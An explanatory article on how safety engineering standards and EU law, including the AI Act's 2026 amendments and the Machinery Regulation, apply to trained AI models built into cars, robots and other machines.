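# Safety requirements for AI built into vehicles, industrial robots and other machines

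## What changes when AI is one part of a larger machine

Embedded AI is artificial intelligence that works as one part of a physical machine, such as a car or an industrial robot. Two bodies of rules apply to its safety. General AI requirements cover AI systems of any kind and treat the AI system as the product, while sector law covers the safety of one kind of machine and treats the whole machine as the product. Engineers also had standards and methods for proving cars and robots safe long before trained models were built into them. Lawmakers and engineers disagree about how to fit the two bodies of rules together when the same software falls under both.

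The AI component is the trained model plus the processing before and after it that makes it usable in the machine. The encompassing system is the whole vehicle, robot or machine that contains the component. The integrator is the company that builds the component into the machine and is responsible for the result.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes how a self-driving car uses an AI model that finds stop signs in camera images. Software first evens out the light in each image, removes sensor noise and rejects images that are too dark or too noisy. The model's only task is then to draw a box around each object and label it. The labels go into a database of nearby objects, which also takes in data from the car's other information channels. A separate decision unit reads the database and controls the brakes.

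In a factory, a similar camera model might find people near a robot arm, and a controller would slow or stop the arm when someone came too close. An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop without endangering anyone, so a false alarm mostly just delays production. But workers may start to switch off a safeguard that stops the line too often. By contrast, a car that stops for a sign that does not exist risks a rear-end collision, as Hawkins points out.

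### When an error becomes a hazard

An error in the AI component is a wrong output, such as missing a stop sign or placing a person two metres from where they stand. A hazard is a state of the whole machine that can hurt someone. Whether an error leads to a hazard depends on factors outside the model's control. For a missed stop sign, the most obvious factor is the vehicle's stopping distance.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, add the distance the car covers before it reacts to the distance it needs to brake:

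stopping distance in metres = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is speed in kilometres per hour, r is reaction time in seconds and f is the friction of the road. On dry asphalt (f = 0.75), with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 5.84 metres to stop from 10 miles per hour and 25.84 metres to stop from 30. On wet asphalt (f = 0.25), it needs 50.72 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour.

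The same researchers drove a simulated car at 30 miles per hour towards a stop sign partly hidden by a parked ambulance, in clear weather, and ran five object-detection models on the camera images. At the distance the car needed to stop, the models' average confidence that a stop sign was there was close to zero. It passed the chosen threshold of 0.75 only within 13.55 metres of the sign, too late to stop. For a car travelling at 10 miles per hour with the same models and the same late detection, the formula gives a stop with more than seven metres to spare. The models were general-purpose detectors trained on everyday photographs, not a carmaker's own software, so the distances illustrate the mechanism but are little guide to how any car on the road would perform.

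Time matters as well as distance, because a camera captures many frames of each sign and one missed frame does little harm if the next few are right. In Hawkins's example, the vehicle's safety analysis sets a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The resulting requirement is that the model correctly detect signs in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of them. The 80-metre figure depends on assumptions about the car. By the formula above, that distance is enough to stop from about 60 miles per hour on dry asphalt, but only from just under 40 on wet.

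Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a standard accuracy score as much as a missed car 10 metres straight ahead. They took the errors of three perception systems on two public driving datasets and calculated how hard the car would have had to brake or swerve because of each one. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen for a critical event. In one recording, the system missed a car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, but the braking required peaked at a moderate 2.4 metres per second squared because both cars were slowing to a halt.

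The method is rough. It ignores lanes, and in one of the two collections roughly 90% of the missed cars it ranked as critical were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues offer it for picking out errors worth studying, not for certifying safety. Even so, the figures make it hard to treat a count of errors as a measure of danger. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) makes the same distinction by defining operating conditions as suitable for a perception component when the probability of a hazard stays under a set limit, even if some misperceptions remain.

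The robot arm is another example of how an error rate that is tolerable in one machine can be deadly in another. If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and it needs half a second to stop, they cover 0.8 metres in that time. If the camera model also misses them for the first half second, they cover 1.6 metres before the arm stops. They are unharmed if the monitored zone begins two metres from the arm, but injured if it begins one metre away. A light barrier that cuts the arm's power whenever someone crosses it, regardless of the camera model's output, would make the miss harmless in both layouts.

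### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Safety engineers divide the ways in which an electronic system can become dangerous into two groups, and each has its own standards.

Functional safety deals with faults. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. The general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508. The engineer starts with a hazard, such as a pressure vessel that could burst, and specifies a safety function to guard against it, such as a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. A risk assessment then sets how reliable the function must be, on a scale of four safety integrity levels. A level 1 function makes the harmful event 10 to 100 times rarer, and a level 4 function makes it 10,000 to 100,000 times rarer.

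Two kinds of failure can stop the valve from working. Random hardware failures happen when parts degrade, and engineers can estimate how often they will occur. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, software or maintenance, and a design mistake is in every copy of the product from the start. Systematic failures are the larger worry in complex systems. IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, 44% of which were caused primarily by problems in the specification.

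ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, adapts IEC 61508 to the electronics of road vehicles. It addresses hazards from malfunctions in those electronics and grades its requirements from A, the least strict, to D. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2023), or ISO 13849-1, is the counterpart for machinery. It sorts safety functions into five performance levels and measures how often they fail dangerously per hour. The light barrier beside the robot arm is a typical device covered by this standard.

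Safety of the intended functionality concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in how well the sensors and software perform. ISO 21448 applies if a car misses a half-hidden sign because the model does not recognise it, even though the camera and computer work properly, while ISO 26262 applies if the car misses a sign because a camera cable has short-circuited. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is meant for functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to assess the surroundings, not for established ones such as airbags.

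### Why a trained model strains both branches

A programmer who writes a conventional safety function states what it must do, and a reviewer can check each line of code against that statement. Developers train a model to recognise stop signs by showing it labelled images and using a procedure that adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs match the labels well enough. Nobody writes the recognition rules, so the model has no line for "red octagon" that a reviewer could check.

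Engineers lose some of the usual evidence for functional safety when a machine includes a trained model. One measure of software testing in ISO 26262 is branch coverage, the share of a program's decision branches that tests have run through. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a few images can exercise almost all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it will handle the next one. Engineers also cannot apply the failure estimates they use for worn relays, because a weakness left by training is systematic. It is present in every car of the series but appears only in certain scenes. Specification, where so many of the British incidents began, is also the weakest point of a trained model, because developers use training largely for tasks that they cannot fully specify.

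ISO 21448 fits better, because a model that works as built but still misses a sign has a functional insufficiency, almost by definition. The conditions that trigger the failure are hard to find. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to illustrate three kinds of gap. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions a European car was designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. A model tuned for the best overall score may also fail to detect one particular sign. A designer can exclude Chinese signs in the specification, but the other two gaps show up only in data or tests, if at all.

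Performance can change unevenly as conditions change, which makes testing harder. In one simulation, Vassilev and colleagues altered the colour, contrast and texture of a stop sign and approached it in bright, clear weather. The models' average confidence was about 0.65 at distances from 44 to 35 metres, fell to about 0.15 at 32 metres, and recovered only to about 0.40 at the stopping distance. Someone who had tested at 40 metres and expected higher confidence at closer range would have been wrong. Retraining also makes testing harder, because evidence about the old model may not hold for the new one.

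Standards bodies have only partly addressed this. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists a third edition of IEC 61508 as expected in early 2027. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sorts AI software into three classes. The standard alone would apply to class I, while class II would also need a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft extends the integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software. For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, already connects the two branches by extending both vehicle standards to AI.

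### What the law asks for and how makers show safety

General AI requirements are largely similar wherever they appear, and the leading example is the EU AI Act's set of duties for high-risk systems. The provider must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, use training and test data of adequate quality, keep technical documentation, build the system to record logs, and supply instructions for use. People must be able to oversee the system and intervene. The system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and the provider must keep monitoring it after sale. Some of these duties apply easily to the stop-sign model, but others are harder to interpret. For example, it is not obvious what human oversight of a single detection means when the car has about a second to react.

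Conformity assessment checks that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. The maker or an outside body carries it out, depending on the product and the law. Laws tend to state broad aims, and in the EU, harmonised standards supply the technical detail. If a maker follows one of these standards, the product is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Otherwise, the maker must prove by other means that the product meets them. In practice, much of the argument over embedded AI is about which assessment applies and which standards count.

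The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work safely, such as the roads, weather and speeds for a car, or the floor layout and lighting for a robot cell. Claims about the system's safety hold only under those conditions. A safety case sets out those claims. Hodge and colleagues describe it as documented evidence joined to a structured chain of arguments, which someone must approve before deployment and the operator must keep up to date afterwards. Engineers derive the requirements for each AI component by starting from the hazards of the whole system and working out how the component could contribute to them.

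### Five views and four questions

Some argue that AI-specific law should apply to AI in every product, including machines, because learned behaviour brings risks that older product law was not designed for. Others would leave embedded AI to sector law, amended where necessary, so that the maker of a car or robot has to comply with only one set of rules.

The other three are about engineering. Some would judge the whole vehicle or machine by how safely it behaves and set no separate test for the model inside. Others would set safety requirements for the AI component itself and ask for evidence that it meets them. A third group would put conventional safeguards, such as the light barrier, around the AI so that the machine stays safe even when the model is wrong. Engineers often combine these approaches, but they disagree about which one the safety case should mainly rely on.

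The five views differ on four questions. Can engineers turn a safety target for the whole system, meaning the highest acceptable rate of a dangerous event, into a number that the AI component must meet? Where do these machines fail, according to operating records and accident investigations? Which general AI obligations change meaning inside a machine, and which no longer apply? And who is responsible for the model when the integrator has bought it from someone else?

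## The case for AI-specific law in every product

Supporters of AI-specific law want one set of rules for trained models, whether they are in a lift, a toy or a forklift truck. They argue that trained models bring risks that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote older product laws. They also argue that fairness requires giving a worker who relies on a model to stop a machine at least as much legal protection as a job applicant whose application a model screens. The EU AI Act comes closest to putting this view into law, although with large exceptions. Cars have been outside its full set of duties from the start, and machinery has been since July 2026.

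### Risks that come with the model

Recital 37 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act in July, lists five risks inherent in AI systems: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and a lack of transparency. According to the recital, the Act addresses these risks and so complements product law without duplicating it. Recitals explain a law's aims but create no duties.

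All five can matter in a machine. A person detector trained mostly on pictures of people standing up may be biased and miss someone kneeling to pick up a dropped box. The erratic confidence of the models in Vassilev and colleagues' stop-sign simulation is an example of unpredictable behaviour. A model with poor robustness could make mistakes when a warehouse changes its lamps. An attacker might make a model misread a scene by placing a printed pattern in front of the camera, without touching the software. A lack of transparency makes it hard to find out afterwards why a model missed someone.

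TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) uses a similar list to argue for a single law. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five German testing and certification companies, says that badly chosen training data or missing human oversight can cause harm in a medical device, a lift or a toy, so the rules on training data and oversight should not depend on the product.

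This argument is convincing about the causes of error, but the consequences vary between machines, as in the example of the missed stop sign. The Act allows for this variation by requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy in Article 15 and tests against thresholds that suit the system's purpose in Article 9. A general law can require every maker to set a threshold and test against it, but someone who knows the machine still has to choose the threshold.

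### Gaps in the older laws

TÜV AI.Lab also searched the 12 EU product laws then listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I for any mention of AI or of self-developing or autonomous systems. Products covered by Section A face the full set of high-risk duties. Eleven of the laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment, contained no AI-specific requirements. The twelfth, the Machinery Regulation, contained some, but TÜV AI.Lab read them as covering only autonomous mobile machines and machines whose behaviour keeps developing by itself. On that reading, they would not cover a fixed robot arm whose model stops learning after training.

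A law that never mentions AI can still apply to it. TÜV AI.Lab accepts that a lift with an AI controller would remain under the general safety requirements for lifts, so its doors must still not crush anyone. But checking compliance is difficult because a trained model has no written rules to review. An inspector needs to know what data it was trained on and how it behaves in conditions those data did not cover, and the older laws contain no rules written for that kind of evidence.

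For toys, lawmakers had deliberately relied on the AI Act. The new Toy Safety Regulation, which replaces the old directive in August 2030, sets no AI requirements, and its recitals refer makers of AI toys to the Act. During the 2026 negotiations, the European Parliament backed a plan to move whole product sectors out of the Act's direct scope. TÜV AI.Lab predicted that this would leave AI in those products unregulated for five to ten years, because lawmakers would have to amend each sector law and standards bodies would then have to write new standards.

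The final law moved only machinery and gave the European Commission a faster way to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, so the prediction was never tested. TÜV AI.Lab's owners also sell testing and certification, so they have a commercial interest in keeping the Act broad.

*Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026) is an open letter to German and European politicians. Its signatories include both testing bodies (TÜV-Verband and DEKRA) and civil-society groups (AlgorithmWatch, The Future Society and the Open Knowledge Foundation). They add the economic argument that if each sector law had its own AI clauses, companies would face different standards, timetables and test procedures, and small firms would suffer most. This is a real concern for a supplier that sells the same person detector to makers of several kinds of product, but a company that makes only lifts gains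 much less from having the same AI rules as a toy maker.

### The trade unions' forklift

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has argued the workers' side in most detail. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a warehouse driver whose forklift uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the brakes. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes. The system does not recognise the person, so the emergency brake stays off, and the driver stops the truck by hand with metres to spare. Afterwards, there is no record that would let the driver or a safety representative work out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

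The story is invented, but it shows that, besides a low accident rate, the unions want proof that the system works in real working conditions and the ability to investigate when it does not. Without records, the blame could easily fall on the driver. Ståhl and Romani, both senior ETUC officials, insist that it belongs with those who design, make and deploy the technology.

Article 12 of the AI Act helps by requiring high-risk systems to log events that help to identify dangerous situations. But if a log showed only that the system detected nobody, the driver could not tell from it whether the cause was a dirty lens or a gap in the training data.

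The delay for machinery is less unusual than Ståhl and Romani suggest when they complain that it now faces two years in limbo, until the Commission has written replacement rules. The amendment that moved machinery out of Section A also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in all Annex I products to 2 August 2028, which is also the deadline for the new machinery rules to apply. Machinery makers would therefore have had until the same day if machinery had stayed in Section A.

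Their better argument is that the Commission could leave safeguards out of the new machinery rules. Manufacturers may rely on standards developed for the AI Act in the meantime, but a standard only describes how to meet a legal requirement, so it cannot make an omitted safeguard compulsory.

### How the Act classifies embedded AI

Article 6(1) sets out which embedded AI counts as high-risk. The assessment has three steps:

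1. One of the laws in Annex I must cover the product. The list is exhaustive, and the Act does not extend those laws to new products.
2. The AI system must be a safety component of that product, or be the product itself.
3. That law must require third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body, for the product.

Most disputes are about the second step. Under the amended Article 3(14), a component qualifies as a safety component if it meets either of two tests, which can be called the purpose test and the failure test. It meets the purpose test if it fulfils a safety function. The amendment defines this term for the first time, requiring that the component's intended purpose be to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component meets the failure test if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property, whatever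 its purpose.

The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has considerable influence over the purpose test, because the intended purpose is whatever its instructions, technical documents and sales material state. It has less control over the failure test, which depends on how the machine behaves. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count missed detections, false alarms, late responses and gradual loss of performance as possible failures. On that reading, the failure test covers functional insufficiencies as well as broken parts. The danger from a failure must be more than theoretical.

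The European Commission published these draft guidelines in May, before the amendment became law. They are not binding, and as the Commission notes, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Some product laws let a maker skip assessment by an outside body if it follows harmonised standards. The Commission's draft still treats such products as meeting the third step's condition, on the grounds that the law has singled them out for closer scrutiny. A maker therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by choosing to assess the product itself. A new Article 6(1c) excludes products that need an outside check only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

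The amendment also added two paragraphs about safety components. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

### Three models in a warehouse robot

A robot arm that moves boxes in a warehouse might use three trained models. One detects people, another predicts when parts will need maintenance, and the third plans how to grip each box. The arm is machinery, so the Machinery Regulation's categories determine whether it needs an outside check, and any AI duties will come through that regulation. Classification still falls under Article 6(1). In this example, the arm meets the third-party condition.

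The person detector clearly passes the purpose test, because it is meant to prevent injury by stopping the arm when someone comes near. The Commission's draft gives almost the same example. Marketing the detector as a productivity tool would not help the provider. The detector would still pass the failure test, because a person it missed could be hurt.

Whether the maintenance predictor counts as a safety function depends on what it monitors. The draft lists detecting maintenance needs as a safety function where skipping the maintenance could hurt someone. A model that predicts wear in the arm's brakes would qualify, but one that predicts when the suction cups will begin to lose their grip, so that the warehouse can order spares, would not, as long as a dropped box could not hit anyone. If one model does both jobs, Article 6(1a) does not exclude it, because it is not used *solely* for purposes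 unrelated to safety.

The grasp planner is the hardest to classify. It chooses where to grip each box and how to swing it to the conveyor. Its purpose is to move more boxes per hour, which is performance optimisation, so it fails the purpose test and seems to fit the exclusion in Article 6(1a). But a bad plan could cause a heavy box to hit a worker, and that risk makes the planner a safety component under Article 6(1b).

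### Where the two new paragraphs conflict

Article 6(1a) classifies a model by its use, while Article 6(1b) classifies it by the consequences of its failure. The two tests often give the same result for a model that recommends music or forecasts demand. They differ in machines that move heavy objects, where a model meant to save time may also control the movement. Article 6(1b) applies "notwithstanding" Article 6(1a), so when the two conflict, the danger to people determines the classification. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the text Parliament adopted, similarly states that functions that only assist users or optimise performance are exempt from the high-risk duties if their failure poses no risk to health or safety.

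Article 6(1a) therefore excludes very little. A model that has no safety purpose and whose failure endangers nothing already falls outside the definition of a safety component. On the wording, Article 6(1a) seems to remove only AI that can damage property but cannot hurt people, because Article 3(14) counts danger to property, whereas Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose the grasp planner works in a sealed cell where it can smash stock but cannot reach a person. It would meet the failure test in the definition, but Article 6(1a) would then exclude it if a court accepted that broken stock is unrelated to safety. Article 6(1b) would not bring it back.

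Neither paragraph makes clear whether to judge a model on its own or together with the safeguards around it. The Commission's draft favours looking at the whole product. In its example, a model that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component if the appliance's design allows a malfunction to produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. By the same reasoning, a light barrier that cuts the arm's power independently could take the grasp planner out of the high-risk category, as long as the arm could not throw a box past the barrier. Makers would then have good reason to install simple safeguards, but also to overstate what those safeguards can do.

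IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, objected that the deal weakened the definition of a safety component. But the deal kept the failure test, which still covers most of what the unions worry about. Ståhl and Romani warn that any further narrowing could remove AI-supported braking from the high-risk category. As the law stands, the forklift's emergency braking would pass both tests.

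### How the Act avoids double work

Lifts are still in Section A, so the full set of AI duties will apply directly to a lift maker. If the maker uses a trained model to time the doors and detect obstacles in the doorway, the Commission's draft treats the model as a safety component because a malfunction could injure a passenger, even if the maker's aim was efficiency. Product law already requires the maker to show that the lift is safe, and the maker does not have to set up a second system for the AI duties.

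Article 8(2) lets the maker include the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation in procedures that product law already requires. Article 17(3) allows the same for quality management and Article 9(10) for risk management. An engineer listing the ways a door could trap someone would add to the same list that the model may overlook a child's hand or a walking stick. Article 11(2) calls for a single technical file that covers both laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, includes all four provisions, which predate the amendment. This supports the unions' claim that the Act already guarded against duplicate paperwork before machinery was removed from it.

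Article 43(3) combines the assessments as well. The maker follows the procedure in the lift law, which then also covers the AI requirements and a check of the maker's quality management. One outside body can carry out the whole assessment. During a transition period, bodies approved under the product laws may check the AI requirements if they have already shown that they meet certain conditions in the AI Act. They must apply for approval under the Act itself by late January 2028, 18 months after the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

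The new Article 2(13) goes further by allowing the Commission to limit or remove specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Commission may do so if a Section A law already gives equal or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the overall level of protection does not fall. It must adopt detailed rules by 2 August 2027, specifying which AI systems and duties they cover.

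### Duplication and cost

Industry's main objection is that companies already under strict product law must now also meet a second regulator's safety requirements. In a joint letter, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for digital companies, and its co-signatories described a "double or even triple layer of regulation" affecting makers of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, among others.

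Supporters of the Act can answer that Article 2(13) allows the Commission to remove an AI Act duty when a product law already contains an equivalent one. Where the product law has no equivalent, they can argue, the AI duty adds protection in return for its cost. TÜV AI.Lab's count suggests that duties without an equivalent are more common, at least among those such as the duties on training data. The Commission could find overlap in general duties such as risk management, which medical device law already imposes.

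The reply is weaker on timing, because the Commission's rules under Article 2(13) and its guidelines on combining procedures are both due in August 2027, only a year before the duties begin. Companies that take several years to design a product have to start before they know which duties will remain. The European Parliament and Council concede in recital 2 that late standards and late national preparations have made compliance more burdensome than expected.

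Late standards could also keep some makers from using a cheaper route to market. Some product laws let a maker assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Article 43(3) preserves that option only if the maker has also followed harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, covering every AI requirement. Under the article, a high-risk AI component does not by itself force a maker to use an outside body, but makers cannot use the self-assessment route until those standards or specifications exist.

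The cost to manufacturers is disputed. IndustriAll Europe asked whether there was evidence that keeping machinery in Section A burdened them disproportionately. Recital 42, which justifies removing machinery from that section, says only that applying both laws "might lead to overlaps".

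## The case for leaving embedded AI to product-sector law

Supporters of sector law would have the rules for each product cover whatever is new about AI. A robot maker would then work with one set of requirements and answer to one authority, and people who know robots would judge the trained model. When the EU took this approach for machinery in July 2026, the European Parliament and Council cited a possible overlap with the AI Act and, in recital 42, the "specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector". They do not explain what is specific about machinery, but the machinery law itself suggests an answer.

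### Starting from the hazards of the machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, or Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The essential health and safety requirements in Annex III are binding, but most apply only where a machine presents the hazard they address. The manufacturer must first try to design out the hazard, then add protective measures against any remaining risk, and only then rely on warnings and training.

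If a robot arm's camera model misses people too often, this order points to solutions outside the model. The maker could compensate by fencing off the arm, slowing it down or rearranging the work so that nobody needs to come near. Retraining the model is also an option, but perhaps a poor one. The AI Act requires risk management too, but its requirements on accuracy, training data and logging concern the AI system itself.

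The recitals in the signed text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) support this approach. According to recital 33, the safety of the whole machine depends on how its components interact. According to recital 31, the manufacturer is best placed to assess the machine because it knows the design and the production process. Someone who assessed only a robot's AI model would know the model's delay but not how far the robot's arm travels before it stops.

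Machinery makers also worry that disagreement over which products need which assessment can affect their choice of machine architecture, especially where software is involved. Functional safety is part of the deeper layers of that architecture, as four European associations point out in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). The associations represent makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and materials-handling equipment.

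Sector authorities also collect accident data. Every five years, EU governments must send the European Commission information on accidents, near misses and defects for the riskier categories of machinery. The Commission can then add or remove categories, or move one to a stricter procedure. In practice, a contractor analysing the data had to work with inconsistent national figures and limited detail, according to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Members of the group stressed the need to find out whether the machine itself was at fault in each accident. Without that information, the data can hardly show whether a trained model was at fault.

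### How much simpler is it?

The Commission can now write the AI requirements with machines in mind, which is a more important gain than simpler conformity assessment. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, presents the gain as one assessment instead of two. This overstates the saving, because Article 43(3) of the AI Act already combined the two.

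The sector approach does less to ensure that inspectors understand the AI model. Under the AI Act, an outside body that wants to check AI in lifts or toys must apply for a designation that names the technologies it can assess, such as systems that process images and video. The Act's list of designation codes has no entry for machinery, so a body that checks the trained model in a robot will need only its designation under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission's new power does not change this, because it covers requirements for machines, not for the bodies that inspect them.

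### How Section B works

Section B is the second list of product laws in the AI Act's Annex I. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by these laws from almost all of the Act's rules for high-risk AI. The provisions that still apply are the classification test in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing in real conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with timing and review. The Act's provisions on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new systems, apply only once the sector law has incorporated the AI requirements.

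Cars, aircraft, trains, marine equipment and farm tractors have been in Section B from the start. When the Commission writes detailed rules for AI safety components in these sectors, it must take into account the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A carmaker whose software detects stop signs therefore has no direct duty under Article 10 to show that its training images were adequate. It has such a duty only if the vehicle approval rules contain one. For automated driving, those rules draw heavily on United Nations regulations.

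"Taken into account" is a weak instruction, because the Commission could consider the training-data requirement and conclude that existing vehicle tests already deal with the problem. There is also no deadline. In recital 27, the European Parliament and Council expect the sector laws to incorporate matching requirements only "in due course".

Under Article 2(2), the high-risk obligations do not apply directly to vehicles at any date. This arrangement is easy to misread. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, gives vehicle safety components as an example of products whose high-risk obligations begin on 2 August 2028.

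Sector laws also have boundaries between them. The Machinery Regulation excludes type-approved road vehicles but covers machinery mounted on them. On a lorry with a crane, a model that monitors the road would fall under vehicle law, while a model that detects people under the crane would fall under machinery law. If both used the same person detector, its supplier would have to satisfy two sets of rules.

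### Aviation's translation of the Act

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed specifications for AI trustworthiness that would give aviation its own version of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal applies to machine-learning systems that assist people or work together with them. It mainly covers how developers build and check the AI, how people work with it, and ethics. The agency planned to adapt the specifications to individual fields of aviation in a second step.

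Supporters of sector law have this kind of translation in mind. Human oversight is hard to interpret for a single detection in a moving car, but easier when the designer knows who is in the cockpit and what that person is doing. However, the agency started with a general AI text for all of aviation and left the specific fields for later. This is the AI Act's method on a smaller scale, and it suggests that trained models raise some of the same problems in very different products.

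The original AI Act had also missed parts of aviation law. The 2026 regulation amended seven more articles of that law to include the instruction to take the AI requirements into account.

### How machinery moved

In their September 2025 paper, the machinery associations asked the Commission to delay the Machinery Regulation's requirement for outside assessment of certain machine-learning safety systems until at least 24 months after official guidance had settled what the requirement meant. They did not ask for Section B. ETUC, the trade union confederation, opposed the delay, arguing that outside assessment of such systems is crucial to safety.

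IBF Solutions, which sells software and training for machinery compliance, reports in *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* that a revised paper in early 2026 dropped the AI demand without giving a reason. The revised paper dealt only with cybersecurity and, according to IBF Solutions, put compliance costs at more than one million euros per platform architecture. That figure supports the associations' case on cybersecurity but is not evidence of what the AI rules would cost.

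The move was a late addition to the amending regulation. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of governments' comments from February, still gives the regulation a title that names only the AI Act and the aviation law as laws to be amended. In it, Denmark wrote that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main aim. The European Parliament later backed moving whole product sectors to Section B, and talks in April ended without agreement.

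In early May, negotiators reached a provisional deal that moved only machinery to product-sector law. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, describe this as a shift of industrial AI towards sector-specific product safety law. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July. Ståhl and Romani, the ETUC officials, blame the change on sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

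### What replaces the old duties

The Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it writes under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. The European Parliament and Council require these acts to reflect the relevant parts of:

- Articles 8 to 15, the core requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to accuracy
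- Article 17 on quality management
- Article 19 on keeping the logs
- Article 72 on monitoring after sale
- Article 73 on reporting serious incidents.

The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. This is a much firmer instruction than the one for cars and aircraft, which has no deadline and covers only Articles 8 to 15. The Commission still has some choice over which requirements are "relevant" and what it means to reflect them. The list also omits some duties, such as those of the companies that use the system.

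Machinery makers will still have to use the AI Act, because the delegated acts will cover AI that is high-risk under its Article 6(1), and makers must check whether those acts cover a model. The two laws also define a safety component differently. A component qualifies under the AI Act if its failure endangers people, while the Machinery Regulation also requires it to have a safety function, be sold separately and not be needed for the machine to work. The model that plans a robot arm's grip can meet the AI Act's definition but not the Machinery Regulation's, because its purpose is to move boxes and the arm cannot work without it.

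Until the Machinery Regulation has its own harmonised standards for AI, a machine that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the regulation's Annex III as regards high-risk AI. This presumption is of little use so far. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as under development. Annex III also does not yet contain the requirements that most of these standards would help a maker to meet.

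### What the Machinery Regulation already requires

The Machinery Regulation contains some rules on machine learning even without the delegated acts. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, a law review article, treats its coverage of robot autonomy and self-evolving behaviour as a central feature. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the maker intends. For machines with self-evolving behaviour that can work with varying levels of autonomy, Annex III adds three requirements for the control system:

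1. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
2. It must be possible to record data on safety-related decisions made by software, and to keep them for a year.
3. It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it remains safe.

The first requirement makes sense for a machine but would be hard to write for AI in general. An engineer can enforce it with mechanical stops or a separate controller, whatever the model does. Where relevant, such machines must also respond appropriately to people, for example to their words or gestures, and communicate what they are about to do.

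The rules for control systems in general also require the machine to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. These records must remain available for five years after the upload. An investigator could use them to find out which version of a person detector was running on the day of an accident.

Ståhl and Romani go too far when they write that the Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. But the recording duties would not solve the problem in their forklift story. Both kinds of record exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These provisions give the driver and the safety representative no right to see the records. The one-year duty might not apply to the forklift, because it depends on whether the braking system counts as self-evolving.

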